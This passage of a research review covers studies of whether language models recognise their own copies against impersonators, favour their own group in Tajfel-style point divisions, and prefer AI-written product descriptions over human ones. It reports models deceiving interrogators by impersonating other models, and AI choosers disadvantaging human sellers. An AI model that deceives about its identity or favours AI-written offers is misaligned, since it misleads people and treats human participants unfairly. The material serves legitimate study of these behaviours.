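| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73% | 74% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68% | 68% | 71% |
| Grok 4.20 | 54% | 60% | 54% |
| GPT-5.4 | 53% | 91% | 90% |
| Ministral 8B | 52% | 34% | 19% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 51% | 70% | 75% |
| Qwen3 32B | 49% | 41% | 43% |
| Mistral Large | 39% | 56% | 50% |

Only Gemini and the two Claude models clearly beat guessing. The other six interrogators, including Mistral Large at 39%, scored within about 16 points of the guessing rate, a difference that chance could produce with this many games.

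GPT-5.4 was the best imitator by a wide margin, passing for the interrogator's own model in 73 of 80 games, but it was barely better than chance at recognising itself. GPT-4.5 showed a similar gap between imitation and recognition in the tests where the task was to judge who was human.

The combined scores imply that the nine interrogator models accepted 71 of 90 genuine copies (79%) and 455 of 720 imitators (63%). Their overall success rate was therefore about 58%, an advantage of 0.08, and most of their mistakes were accepting imitators. They usually believed an AI that presented itself as a copy, just as the models that questioned hidden humans and AIs usually believed an AI that presented itself as human. Models may tend to believe what a partner says about itself, which would explain both results, but the two experiments used different models and questions.

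### What the interrogators asked

Mitropolsky and colleagues extracted 12,092 questions from 1,547 of the games and sorted them with a simple set of rules. About 42% of the questions concerned the partner's identity, style, formatting, policies, exact obedience to instructions or view of itself. In the interrogators' opening messages, this share was 52%. Only 19% of all the questions were substantive problems in mathematics, science, coding or reasoning.

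The style questions were often about being an AI. One interrogator asked its partner to complete a sentence on the most interesting thing about being an AI. Another asked what its partner liked most about being one, and Gemini, which was impersonating Grok, answered with jokes about taxes and the number 42. An imitator can prepare for such questions if it knows the target's reputation. A hard technical problem might expose a weaker model, but it wouldn't distinguish between two models that can both solve it.

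In one exchange, Opus 4.6 failed to recognise that Gemini 3.1 Pro was imitating it, even after asking a good question. Opus asked whether its partner was performing "Claude-ness" more than usual. Gemini admitted that it was, and that an earlier answer mentioning ozone and Dostoevsky had been a performance. Opus thought this admission was just what a reflective Claude model would say. It also noticed that every answer fitted Claude's image so well that "it almost makes me more suspicious", but it still answered that its partner was the same model.

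Opus had found a good clue but decided against it. If the partner admits to performing in answer to Opus's question, it could be a real copy, which might well be self-conscious under examination, or an imitator that has read about Claude and knows to sound that way.

Sometimes the imitator gives itself away. In another game, Gemini was the interrogator and Opus was pretending to be Gemini. When Gemini pointed out Opus's stylistic habits, Opus stopped denying them and then wrote a haiku that ended with "Claude beneath the veil". Gemini was right, but partly because Opus had stopped pretending. The scores therefore depend on how readily the imitator drops the deception as well as on how well its partner detects it.

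### Practice and longer conversations

Imitators' average acceptance rate fell slightly, from 63% to 61%, when they could question a copy of the target, mostly because Ministral 8B did much worse. Questioning the copy should have helped, since an imitator can always ignore what it learns.

The effect of practice varied by pair. Gemini's impression of Opus went from clearly distinguishable to essentially indistinguishable, and in separate games with a fixed number of questions, one question was enough for it to succeed every time. But Gemini's impression of Mistral Large got worse. The researchers read ten transcripts from pairs in which practice had made the impression worse and found that imitators sometimes reduced the target to a checklist or slogan and exaggerated it. One conversation is a small sample of how a model writes, so an imitator can mistake a passing feature for a permanent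 one.

Being able to send more messages helped interrogators that were already strong. Opus caught Gemini in 40% of games when it could send one message and in 90% when it could send three or more. Gemini's rate of catching Opus rose from 20% to between 70% and 80% with three to five messages. But Ministral 8B accepted Gemini at nearly the maximum rate regardless of how many messages it could send.

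These figures appear to cover only games with imitators, so part of the rise could come from interrogators becoming more suspicious of everyone, including copies. If the rise reflects better judgement, it is the clearest sign so far that a capable model can use a conversation to improve its answer. In the main games, interrogators seldom tried to do this, sending on average between three and four messages out of a possible 40.

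### A third model as the judge

An interrogator that recognises its own copy might be using private knowledge of itself, or it might be good at recognising models in general. To separate these abilities, Mitropolsky and colleagues had a third model question the witness. They gave this third model the name of a model and asked whether the witness was that model. The table shows how often each judge accepted an imitation as genuine.

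| Judge | GPT-5.4 imitating | Gemini imitating | Opus imitating | DeepSeek imitating | Qwen imitating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 66% | 49% | – | 34% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | – | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 87% | 93% | 96% | – | 83% |
| Qwen3 32B | 85% | 84% | 64% | 75% | – |

The researchers attribute Gemini's high scores for spotting imitators to a bias towards answering "imitation", which also makes a judge misclassify genuine cases. DeepSeek and Qwen tended towards the opposite answer. Only Opus distinguished much between the imitators, ranking them roughly as one would expect from their general ability.

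Gemini didn't behave like this when the question was about itself. To score 82% as an interrogator, it must have accepted at least seven of its ten copies. It seems to have recognized Gemini's writing fairly well and other models' writing much less well. This is some evidence that a model can distinguish its own kind from other models, but it comes from one model and only ten copies.

### Recognising one's own writing

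Models have done worse in studies that test self-recognition on standalone text. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) had ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, each write 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words. Each model then read all the texts and answered whether it had written each one. Since nine texts in ten came from other models, answering "no" every time would have been 90% accurate. The models averaged 82% accuracy on the short texts and 72% on the long ones.

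GPT-5 was among the models that almost never claimed to have written a text. In one case it reasoned that it shouldn't claim authorship without being certain. In another it ruled itself out on the grounds that GPT-5 hadn't been released yet. A model's training text mostly dates from before its release, so it contains many examples of older models' writing and few or none of the new model's. If GPT-5.4 shares GPT-5's reluctance, its poor score as an interrogator doesn't necessarily mean that it accepted every impostor, because a judge that rejects nearly everyone also scores near 50%.

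When Bai and colleagues asked which of the ten models had written a text, the answers were right about 10% of the time, no better than chance. At least 94% of the answers named a GPT or Claude model, although those families had written only 40% of the texts. The models' reasoning often associated good writing with the most famous names.

Choi, Li and colleagues (2025) reached a more optimistic conclusion in *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind*. They asked nine models from five families to identify which family had written an answer, and each family scored highest on answers from its own members. For example, GPT models identified their own family's answers to mathematics problems with an F1 of 0.37. But two of the nine models were GPT models, so if all nine supplied equally many answers, a judge that always answered "GPT" would get an F1 of about 0.36. The GPT result could therefore come from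 a habit of naming one's own family rather than from recognition.

Choi and colleagues did find that familiarity helps. Models were right 34% of the time about models released before their own training data ended, and 15% of the time about newer ones. A model's knowledge of AIs is therefore always somewhat out of date, and the model itself is usually newer than any AI it learned about in training.

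A model can also mistake a capable answer for one written by its own type of model. In *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026), a follow-up to the nine-model study, DeepSeek V4 Flash read single answers and estimated the probability that its own type of model had written them. The researchers then trained a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to write answers that raised this estimate. Its accuracy rose by 5 to 13 percentage points on new questions in commonsense reasoning, mathematics, programming and database queries, even though they never gave it a correct answer during training.

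This worked because DeepSeek tended to attribute correct answers to itself. Changing whether an answer was correct affected its judgement much more than adding a formatting cue. In that setting, it would mistake a capable rival for a copy of itself and might not recognise a real copy that made a mistake.

### No humans among the witnesses

All the witnesses in the nine-model study were AIs, so it can't show whether any of the interrogators would recognise a person. The correct answer for a human witness would have been "different model", the same as for every other AI, so an interrogator could get every game right without knowing which of the partners it rejected were people. The questions that worked might also fail with human partners, because many of them assumed the partner was an AI.

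Conversely, a model might easily pick out people but still confuse its own copies with good imitators. The distinction between humans and AIs would then be more usable than the one between itself and other models. Opus 4.6's 73% as an interrogator and 78% as a reader of human and AI transcripts don't settle this, because the tasks and opponents were different.

A model still has a reason to care whether its partner is the same model. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) points out that agents that meet in a negotiation or a market often run on the same model, so their decisions may not be independent. If two copies face the same choice, they will probably choose the same way, so a copy that cooperates can expect the other to cooperate too. This reasoning doesn't require any loyalty to AIs in general, and it wouldn't extend to an unrelated model.

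In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) had four models play a repeated game in which players contribute to a common pot. Telling the models that they were playing against themselves, instead of "another AI agent", significantly changed how much they cooperated. The models didn't have to recognise their opponent, because the researchers told them who it was.

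## How agents divide points when told the other side is human

In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) had agents divide points between members of two groups. The agents favoured their own group when both groups consisted of agents, but not when the researchers described the other group as human.

### Tajfel's minimal-group task

The task comes from the social psychologist Henri Tajfel, who described it in 1970. An experimenter sorts people into groups on an arbitrary basis, such as whether they prefer paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. Each person then divides points between two others, knowing only which group each belongs to. People tend to favour their own group (the in-group) over the other (the out-group). *Truth or Tribe* (2026) notes in its account of Tajfel's work that they do so even when membership has no material consequences.

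People may favour their own group because they expect its members to favour them in return. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) describes a 1996 experiment in which Gagnon and Bourhis tested this idea on 94 undergraduates, assigning them to groups by coin toss. Participants whose results didn't depend on one another discriminated as much as those whose results did. Those who identified strongly with their group discriminated more than those who didn't.

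Language models could pick up a similar habit from human writing. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2023) had 56 models, including GPT-3, GPT-4 and Llama 2, write sentences beginning with "We are" or "They are". A separate program classified each sentence as positive, neutral or negative. In the pooled results, the odds of a positive sentence were 93% higher after "We are", and the odds of a negative one were 115% higher after "They are". For example, if 40% of the "They are" sentences were positive, about 56% of the "We are" sentences would be.

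Human writing has the same slant. In four collections of web text used to train language models, the corresponding figures were 68% and 69%. Most of the models did not differ significantly from this human average. When Hu and colleagues further trained some of the smaller models on tweets by US Republicans and Democrats, the figures rose from 86% to 361% and from 82% to 550%. Removing the positive "We are" tweets and the negative "They are" tweets from the training text largely prevented the increase.

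However, the "we" in these sentences seldom refers to AIs. One model wrote "We are a group of talented young people", as a person might. The study shows that models reproduce the way humans write about groups, but not which group, if any, a model treats as its own.

### Choosing a column

Wang and colleagues used 64 GPT-4o-mini agents. In the all-agent condition, they split the agents at random into two groups of 32. In the human condition, all 64 formed one group, and the researchers told them in the prompt that the other group was entirely human, although no such group existed.

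An agent divided points between two recipients by choosing one of 13 columns in a payoff matrix. It was told each recipient's group but not their identity, and the recipients couldn't find out who had made the choice. The three kinds of matrix differed in how much the other group lost when the agent favoured its own. The table shows five of the columns, with the points for the agent's own group before the slash and those for the other group after it.

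| Matrix | Column 1 | Column 4 | Column 7 | Column 10 | Column 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double-penalty | 12 / −21 | 6 / −9 | 0 / 0 | −9 / 6 | −21 / 12 |
| Equal-penalty | 18 / 6 | 15 / 9 | 12 / 12 | 9 / 15 | 7 / 18 |
| Half-penalty | 19 / −14 | 7 / −8 | −2 / −2 | −8 / 7 | −14 / 19 |

Column 7 is the neutral choice, since both recipients get the same. An agent that chooses column 1 in the equal-penalty matrix gives its own group's member three times as many points as the other recipient. (The 7 in the last column is probably a slip for 6.)

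The agents also divided points between two members of their own group, and between two members of the other group. These cases serve as baselines because group loyalty gives no reason to prefer either recipient. The next table shows the average column chosen, and the table's last column gives the significance of the difference between the mixed pair and each baseline.

| Other group | Matrix | Mixed pair | Both from own group | Both from other group | Significance |
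|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | Double-penalty | 4.67 | 6.78 | 6.72 | *p* ≤ 0.01 |
| Agents | Equal-penalty | 4.17 | 6.84 | 6.88 | *p* ≤ 0.01 |
| Agents | Half-penalty | 2.84 | 6.78 | 6.47 | *p* ≤ 0.01 |
| "Humans" | Double-penalty | 6.73 | 6.70 | 6.86 | *p* > 0.1 |
| "Humans" | Equal-penalty | 6.72 | 6.91 | 6.91 | *p* > 0.1 |
| "Humans" | Half-penalty | 6.95 | 7.05 | 6.94 | *p* > 0.1 |

In the all-agent condition, agents chose columns that were on average 2.1 to 3.9 lower for mixed pairs than for two members of their own group. In the human condition, the difference was at most 0.2 columns. In the equal-penalty matrix, the all-agent average of column 4.17 gave about 14.8 points to the agent's own group and 9.2 to the other. When the other group was supposedly human, the split was about 12.3 to 11.7.

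Wang and colleagues don't report standardised effect sizes. Judging by their standard errors, the shifts in the all-agent condition were roughly five or six standard errors from zero if the averages were independent. The results for the human condition are compatible with a remaining bias of up to about one column, but not with one as large as in the all-agent condition.

Very different choices can produce the same average. In one printed example, an agent chose column 7 whenever the recipients were from the same group and column 1 when they weren't, explaining that it wanted to support its own group member. If every agent had chosen either column 1, the most biased option, or column 7, the perfectly fair one, an average of 4.17 would mean that 47% of them chose column 1.

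The bias was largest in the half-penalty matrix, but agents had another reason to choose column 1 there, because it gives the two recipients a combined 5 points, compared with −4 in column 7. In the double-penalty matrix, the combined total is −9 in column 1 and 0 in column 7. The 2.1-column shift in that matrix is better evidence of favouritism, because the agents helped their own group even though this lowered the combined total.

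When Wang and colleagues swapped the rows of the equal-penalty matrix, the agents moved to the high-numbered columns that now favoured their group, so they weren't simply drawn to low column numbers. The researchers' claim that agents also try to harm the out-group is harder to support. Nearly every column that gives one recipient more gives the other less, so the choices don't show whether the agents aimed to help one group or harm the other.

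### Does fairness depend on believing that the partner is human?

Wang and colleagues explain the results by proposing that, in training, a model learns group favouritism from human text and also learns a norm of treating humans fairly. On their account, the norm holds back the favouritism only while the model believes its partner is human.

The bias disappeared in all three matrices, which fits this account. So does the way the choices changed over time. In the all-agent condition, the bias grew as the agents made more choices and wrote notes on them, while in the human condition the choices for the three kinds of pair became more alike. Corrupting the agents' belief that their partners were human restored the bias, which is evidence that the belief matters, and not just the word "human" in the prompt.

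But the instructions for the all-agent condition make the account less convincing. Wang and colleagues gave each agent the profile of a boarding-school pupil, with a name, an age and interests, and described the recipients as students too. The profile and task instructions they print don't describe anyone as an AI. Agents that believed these instructions would have thought they were dividing points between human children, yet the agents still favoured their own group.

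Perhaps the agents treated the students as characters in an exercise, and the explicit statement that the others were human made them seem like real people. The norm might then apply to real people but not fictional ones. Or the agents might have taken the statement as a sign that someone was checking how they treated humans. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities.

In the all-agent case, the agents favoured Group A over Group B, and the one quoted above spoke of rewarding "my classmate", so this result isn't evidence of solidarity among AIs either. To test for that, the researchers would have had to tell the agents that they and their group were AIs, then compare how they treated a human out-group and an AI out-group.

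A third label would also help, because the human condition replaced a meaningless group with a meaningful one, and any meaningful description might have had the same effect. In *When Trust Collides* (2025), 30 human players played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with partners presented as a human, a rule-based AI or a language model. Using similar labels for the agents' partners could show whether "human" has an effect of its own.

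Even with better labels, the task would test only how agents treat people already identified for them. The researchers defined the groups in advance, so the agents didn't have to detect who belonged to which. The task also doesn't test whether models prefer AI-written offers when nobody tells them who wrote each one.

### Acting out a famous experiment

Tajfel's work appears in many psychology texts, so an agent might recognise the task and produce the result it has read about. Bose (2026) tested this in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* by running classic experiments on language models with and without naming the experiment in the prompt.

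Naming a well-known experiment in the prompt can change how a model behaves. In Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, people judge the length of lines after hearing others give an obviously wrong answer. When Bose presented the task as routine, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B never followed the wrong majority. When the prompt named the Asch experiment, the model followed it 83.3% of the time, sometimes after stating the correct answer.

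The minimal-group task gave a less clear result because gpt-oss-120B often refused to divide the points. Naming the experiment raised the refusal rate from 14.4% to 23.8% with the textbook groups, based on preferences for Klee or Kandinsky, but lowered it from 19.4% to 10.0% with nonsense groups assigned by coin flip. Bose puts little weight on the favouritism in the remaining answers because refusals removed a different share of answers in each condition.

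Giving gpt-oss-120B a persona, whether agreeable or disagreeable, reduced refusals to 4.4% or less. The school-pupil profiles may have had a similar effect on GPT-4o-mini, making it more likely to favour one group than it would have been without them. The refusals also suggest that asking a model to divide points by group can trigger refusals even when neither group is described as human.

Wang and colleagues didn't name Tajfel in their instructions, but they kept his matrix, arbitrary groups and anonymous recipients. Bose hasn't yet tested whether such features are enough for a model to act out the expected result. If they are, recognizing the experiment could also explain how agents divided points when told the other side was human. Tajfel's groups weren't divided into humans and AIs, so labeling the other side human might have made the task look less like the textbook version and given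 the agents no result to imitate.

### When giving points away has a cost

*Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) is the closest replication of the all-agent condition. It covers 15 OpenAI models, including GPT-4o-mini, and three Claude models. Eight agents at a time formed two groups with arbitrary names such as Blue and Gold. No group was described as human, so the study doesn't test whether that label removes the bias.

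In one version of the task, an agent split ten points between a member of each group and could keep none. When GPT-4o-mini had no history to go on, the group labels alone led it to give its own group 2.7 more points than the other, relative to its choices without labels. That gap is 27% of the points in Chen's task, close to the 24% or so that Wang and colleagues found with their equal-penalty matrix, although the matrix limited the gap to 50%. For people, Bose gives a typical figure of around 35%.

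The bias shrank when agents could keep points for themselves. For GPT-4o-mini it fell from 2.7 points to 1.5, and for GPT-5.6 Terra from 9.6 to 2.3. In a separate test, GPT-4.1-mini gave all ten points to one side in more than half of its choices. Deleting the sentence "you receive nothing either way" cut this to a quarter, and allowing the model to keep points cut it to zero. The agents in the matrix experiment read a similar sentence saying they would receive no points in that trial. Some of their favouritism may therefore have depended on having no points of their own to lose.

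Chen also gave agents invented records of ten earlier rounds, to see whether they would copy what their group had done. The table shows how many more points out of ten an agent gave its own group than the other. A negative number means the agent favoured the other group. The first two columns of results show the effect of the label without a record. In the last two, the agents had a record and could keep points.

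| Model | Label only, no cost | Label only, can keep points | Record of groups favouring themselves | Record of own group favouring the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.72 | 1.53 | 5.73 | −5.61 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.24 | 4.36 | 8.23 | −8.10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.00 | 0.01 | 5.61 | −6.72 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.62 | 2.73 | 7.21 | −5.44 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.00 | 0.42 | 5.74 | −5.91 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.00 | −0.08 | 0.83 | −3.23 |

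Most of the models favoured whichever group they had seen their own group favour, whereas a model reciting Tajfel's result would have favoured its own group regardless. This is good evidence against simple recitation when agents have a record to follow, but it doesn't explain the bias from the label alone, which the matrix experiment was designed to measure.

However, copying earlier choices may explain why that bias grew over time. When Chen showed GPT-4o-mini only its own past choices, in which it had favoured its group, the model favoured the group again by 4.5 points. The agents in the matrix experiment kept notes on their earlier choices, so a small initial preference could have reinforced itself.

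Three of the newest models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, showed almost no bias between the two groups from the label alone. No one had mentioned humans to them, so their fairness can't depend on believing that a partner is human. Astra and Sonnet 5.5 still learned to favour their own group from a biased record. Opus 5.5 mostly did not, though it did copy generosity towards the other group.

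How an individual has treated an agent can also matter more than which group the individual belongs to. Chen had some agents choose between a member of their own group who had been stingy to them and a generous outsider. The stronger models gave more to the outsider, while GPT-4o-mini favored the member of its own group by 2.1 points. GPT-4o-mini, the only model used in the matrix experiment, may therefore be unusually influenced by group labels.

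A decisive test would combine the two designs by showing a model ten rounds of AIs favouring AIs and checking whether describing the other group as human stops it from copying the AIs.

### Other decisions with partners labelled human or AI

Outside allocation tasks, a human label sometimes changes a model's behaviour. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) gave 12 open models questions with one correct answer and told them that seven other participants had all chosen the same wrong answer. The instructions truthfully described each model as an AI assistant, which avoids the problem with the school-pupil profiles. The table shows how often the models switched from their own answer to the majority's.

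| Who gave the wrong answer | Followed by the models |
|---|---|
| Participants without group labels | 13.3% |
| AI assistants | 17.4% |
| Humans | 11.8% |
| Members of the model's own colour group | 16.4% |
| Members of the other colour group | 4.2% |

The models followed participants labelled as AIs significantly more often than unlabelled ones (*p* = 0.0075). They followed those labelled as human slightly less often than unlabelled ones, but that difference could easily be chance (*p* = 0.30). They followed members of an arbitrary out-group much less often (*p* = 0.0006). As in the matrix experiment, the models didn't treat humans like an arbitrary out-group, but only the AI label increased a participant's influence.

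Soffer and colleagues suggest that training rewards models for deferring to people, which may cancel out any tendency to discount an out-group. Another possible explanation is that the models already assumed the unlabelled participants were human, so the label added no information. This fits many models' tendency to default to "human" when they judge witnesses. If it is right, the similar figures for humans and unlabelled participants aren't evidence of a special norm.

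The difference between the AI and human labels also depended on whether the models reasoned before answering. When Soffer and colleagues asked them to reason step by step first, the models followed unlabelled majorities only 6.7% of the time, and labelling the majority as AI or human did not significantly change that rate.

Following someone's answer is a sign of trust in their judgement, and a model could trust AIs more without wanting them to have more points. The same ambiguity affects strategic games. In *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (2025), models try to guess two-thirds of the average guess, against opponents described as humans, other AIs or AIs like themselves. A player who expects the others to average 50 should guess about 33, one who expects them to have worked that out should guess about 22, and so on towards zero.

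The guess therefore depends on how well a player expects its opponents to reason, and the paper's main claim is that models rank humans below themselves at reasoning. A model with that view would play differently against people even if it had no preference for AIs. The allocation task largely avoids this problem because the recipients of the points make no decisions.

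## Choices between human-written and AI-written offers with authorship hidden

In the allocation experiments, the agents' prompts identified who was on the other side. An assistant that shops for its user usually sees only the text of each offer, which a person or a model may have written. *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025) tested which offers models choose in that position. When GPT-4 and a person had each described the same product, models chose the offer with GPT-4's description 89% of the time on average, while people chose it 36% of the time.

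### Products, abstracts and films

The human texts were descriptions of 109 products from an e-commerce site, abstracts of 100 scientific papers and Wikipedia plot summaries of 250 films. Five models, all from 2024 or earlier, wrote competing versions: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, Mistral's Mixtral 8x22B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B.

The writing model received each product's title and a list of features that GPT-4 had extracted from the human description, but not the description itself. For each paper it received the full text without the abstract, and for each film only the title and year. Laurito and colleagues asked for abstracts of about the same length as the human ones, because the models otherwise wrote two to three times as much.

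The same five models then chose between the human text and one AI text about the same item, without being told who had written either. They had to recommend one product, one paper for a literature review or one film to buy.

| Items | All AI writers: chosen by models | GPT-4's text: chosen by models | GPT-4's text: chosen by people | GPT-3.5's text: chosen by models | GPT-3.5's text: chosen by people |
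|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 78% | 89% | 36% | 66% | 29% |
| Abstracts | 61% | 78% | 61% | 60% | 49% |
| Films | 63% | 70% | 58% | 56% | 57% |

The first column of percentages averages all 25 combinations of writer and chooser. It uses figures from *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026), a re-analysis of the study's public data. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and declares this as a competing interest.

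The preference was strongest for products. It was weak for GPT-3.5's film summaries, which models and people chose about equally often.

### Showing each pair twice

Many models tend to pick whichever option comes first. Laurito and colleagues therefore showed every pair in both orders. A model that always takes the first text will choose the AI's version once and the human's once, which counts as 50%. If position decides a share *f* of the choices, and the model picks the AI text at a rate *t* in the rest, then

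observed preference = ½ × *f* + (1 − *f*) × *t*.

In the researchers' example, a model that picks by position 80% of the time and chooses the AI text in 90% of the remaining cases would choose the AI text only 58% of the time overall. Picking by position can therefore hide a preference for AI text in this design, but can't create one.

The models' habit of choosing the first option was often strong. In the 27 runs that Żatuchin found with enough detail to measure it, position decided a median of 40% of the items. In one run, GPT-3.5 had the opposite habit and chose the second film summary about 90% of the time. Excluding the items decided by position changed a run's measured preference by an average of 14.5 percentage points.

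### Is the AI's writing simply better?

Models might choose AI descriptions because they are better written. To check this, Laurito and colleagues had 13 research assistants choose between the same kinds of pairs without knowing who wrote them. Six people judged each type of item. The researchers count a preference as bias only to the extent that models choose AI text more often than people do.

People mostly chose the human-written product descriptions, so the models' 89% preference for the AI-written ones can't come from qualities that these people also valued. For abstracts, people also preferred GPT-4's versions, so some of the models' 78% preference may reflect better writing.

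The human figures are rough, though, because they come from only six people, who were assistants doing a job rather than customers. They could also answer "no preference", while the models had to choose. In an earlier version of the study, *AI AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024), the human percentages include the undecided answers in the total. People chose GPT-3.5's product descriptions 94 times out of 322, which is 29% of all answers but 34% of actual choices. For GPT-3.5's abstracts, leaving out the undecided answers raises the figure from 46% to 53%. The published human figures are somewhat different, but if the researchers calculated them in the same way, the gap between models and people is slightly too large. Correcting it would hardly change the result for products, but could remove more than half of the 11-point gap for GPT-3.5's abstracts.

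In *Human Bias in the Face of AI* (2024), human raters who didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each text slightly preferred the AI text for rephrasing, summarising and persuasion. Other people might choose differently, so human preference is not a fixed standard of quality.

In *Reply to Yu et al*, Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) point out that sellers often hire professionals to write product descriptions, so the human texts weren't careless amateur work. They also argue that even if AI prose may just communicate more effectively with AI readers, human sellers would still lose out, which is the risk they wanted to study.

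Both texts described the same item, a limitation that more human judges wouldn't fix. The 2024 prompt told the model to choose even though the products might be "more or less functionally identical", so picking the AI's description didn't leave the model's imaginary client worse off. The 89% shows how models choose between equivalent products, but not whether they would accept a higher price or a worse product because an AI wrote the description. Group favouritism shrank in Chen's experiments when agents had points of their own to lose, and the preference for AI-written descriptions might also shrink if it led to a worse deal.

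### Preference without recognition

A model can favour AI-written text without judging that an AI wrote it. For example, a model that prefers smooth, well-organised prose will favour AI writers if they produce more of it.

The experiment recorded only the texts and the choices, so it cannot show whether the models recognised the AI's writing and favoured it because of its author. Laurito and colleagues say they neither assumed nor tested recognition. They write of identity and discrimination because the choices disadvantage people as a class, whatever the cause. In their reply, Kulveit and colleagues accept that the models may be reacting to "stylistic regularities" of AI prose, and that a halo effect may make the product itself seem better.

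Some models choose AI text much more often than they identify it. In a test by Bhattacharjee and Liu, ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, recognised only two of the 2,000 news articles it had written. Yet GPT-3.5 and the four other models compared here each picked GPT-4's product descriptions over human-written ones at least 77% of the time. The two tests used different texts, so GPT-3.5 may have recognised some of the descriptions, but it probably didn't recognise most of them.

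If style is the cause, people who have a model write their advertisements gain an advantage over people who write their own. Laurito and colleagues call the resulting cost of access to a good model a "gate tax" on taking part in the market. They also suggest that human writing sometimes contains signs of class, nationality or another social identity, which AI prose lacks. Part of the apparent bias against humans could then be a familiar bias against particular social groups.

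### Do models prefer their own writing?

If models were recognising themselves, each should like its own descriptions more than other models do. Żatuchin tested this by comparing choices in which the writer and chooser were the same model with all the others:

own-model premium = average preference for own text − average preference for other models' text.

Each model served equally often as writer and chooser, so neither a generally popular writer nor a chooser that generally liked AI text could create a premium. The premium was 1.3 percentage points for products, −1.0 for abstracts and 5.4 for films. The combined premium was 1.9 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.8 to 4.6.

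Żatuchin checked how easily chance could produce this by trying all 120 ways of pairing the five choosers with the five writers as their supposed "own" models. Seventeen of the pairings gave a premium at least as large as the real one. The test would have detected a true premium of five points 97% of the time, so it is very unlikely that the models strongly prefer their own writing, though the test could have missed a small preference.

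All five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human-written ones between 77% and 95% of the time, and GPT-3.5's between 55% and 76% of the time. Even GPT-3.5 therefore chose GPT-4's descriptions over human ones more often than it chose its own.

This agreement suggests a shared preference, which may come from familiarity. Żatuchin cites work by Wataoka and colleagues in which models gave higher scores to more predictable text, whoever had written it. Models trained on similar material will find similar prose predictable, so they could agree without recognising who wrote a description. The re-analysis didn't measure how predictable the descriptions were, so this explanation remains untested for these choices.

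More recent work on self-preference gives mixed results. According to Żatuchin's review, Yang and colleagues compared 20 model judges on answers of equal quality in 2026 and found that eight favoured their own answers and nine favoured other models'. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) tested for the same bias in hiring, and the review lists it among the studies where the strength of the bias varied by model. But research on search engines that use language models fits the idea that models share preferences. Wu and colleagues found that 79% to 84% of the rules describing which web content Gemini, GPT and Claude preferred were common to all three.

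None of this rules out that models recognise AI writing in general. Five models could each notice that a text was written by some AI and favour it for that reason, without any preferring its own writing. A test of this would change what a model believes about the author while keeping the text the same.

### Changing the stated author

Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, ran this kind of test with literature. Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* tells the same dull story about a bus passenger in 99 styles. The researchers took 30 of these retellings from the published English translation and had GPT-4 write its own version in each style. People and models saw both versions and chose the one that better matched the style.

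Some choosers saw no labels, some saw correct labels, and the rest saw swapped labels that presented the AI's text as human-written and Queneau's as AI-generated. In a second study, 14 models judged versions written by all 14. The table shows how often each group chose the text that an AI had actually written.

| Choosers | No labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 556 people, GPT-4's text | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% |
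| 13 models, GPT-4's text | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% |
| 14 models, text by all 14 | 54.5% | 39.9% | 65.7% |

The models' choices depended far more on the stated author than on the real one. Averaged over the two labelled conditions, the 13 models chose the text labelled human 67% of the time and the text actually written by AI 47% of the time. People also favoured the human label, but swapping the labels moved their choices by 13.7 percentage points, compared with 34.3 for the models.

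One of the styles was a lipogram, which must avoid the letter "e". GPT-4's attempt contained nine "e"s, while the published version had none. The models chose GPT-4's attempt in 11 of 38 cases when it was labelled as AI writing and in 23 of 36 when it was labelled as human writing. People, by contrast, were less likely to choose it when it was labelled as human. Some models wrongly praised GPT-4's attempt for leaving out the letter.

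Naming Queneau in the original labels might have given him an unfair advantage. However, the models showed much the same bias when the labels were only "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", and when the AI text was attributed to "an award-winning AI".

These results make recognition a less likely explanation for the product choices. If a model recognised AI prose and reacted as these models did to an AI label, it would choose AI descriptions less often. But an AI label isn't always a disadvantage, and the reaction may depend on the task. In Soffer and colleagues' experiments, models followed wrong answers more often when the participants giving them were labelled as AIs. Models may also have learned to defer to people when the prompt labels who wrote a text, but not when they recognise this themselves without saying so.

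The unlabelled condition also gave a contrary result. The 13 models showed no preference for GPT-4's text and chose it about six points less often than people did, which is a small bias against AI writing by Laurito and colleagues' measure. Models therefore don't prefer AI prose in every setting. But the result doesn't overturn the one for product descriptions, because the human competitor was a celebrated author whose book the models may have been trained on.

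Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, separated the stated author from the real one in another way. They removed prose style by having ten recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, pick 20 story elements from a list of 200. Each model did this 30 times, and all ten then scored the resulting sets out of seven.

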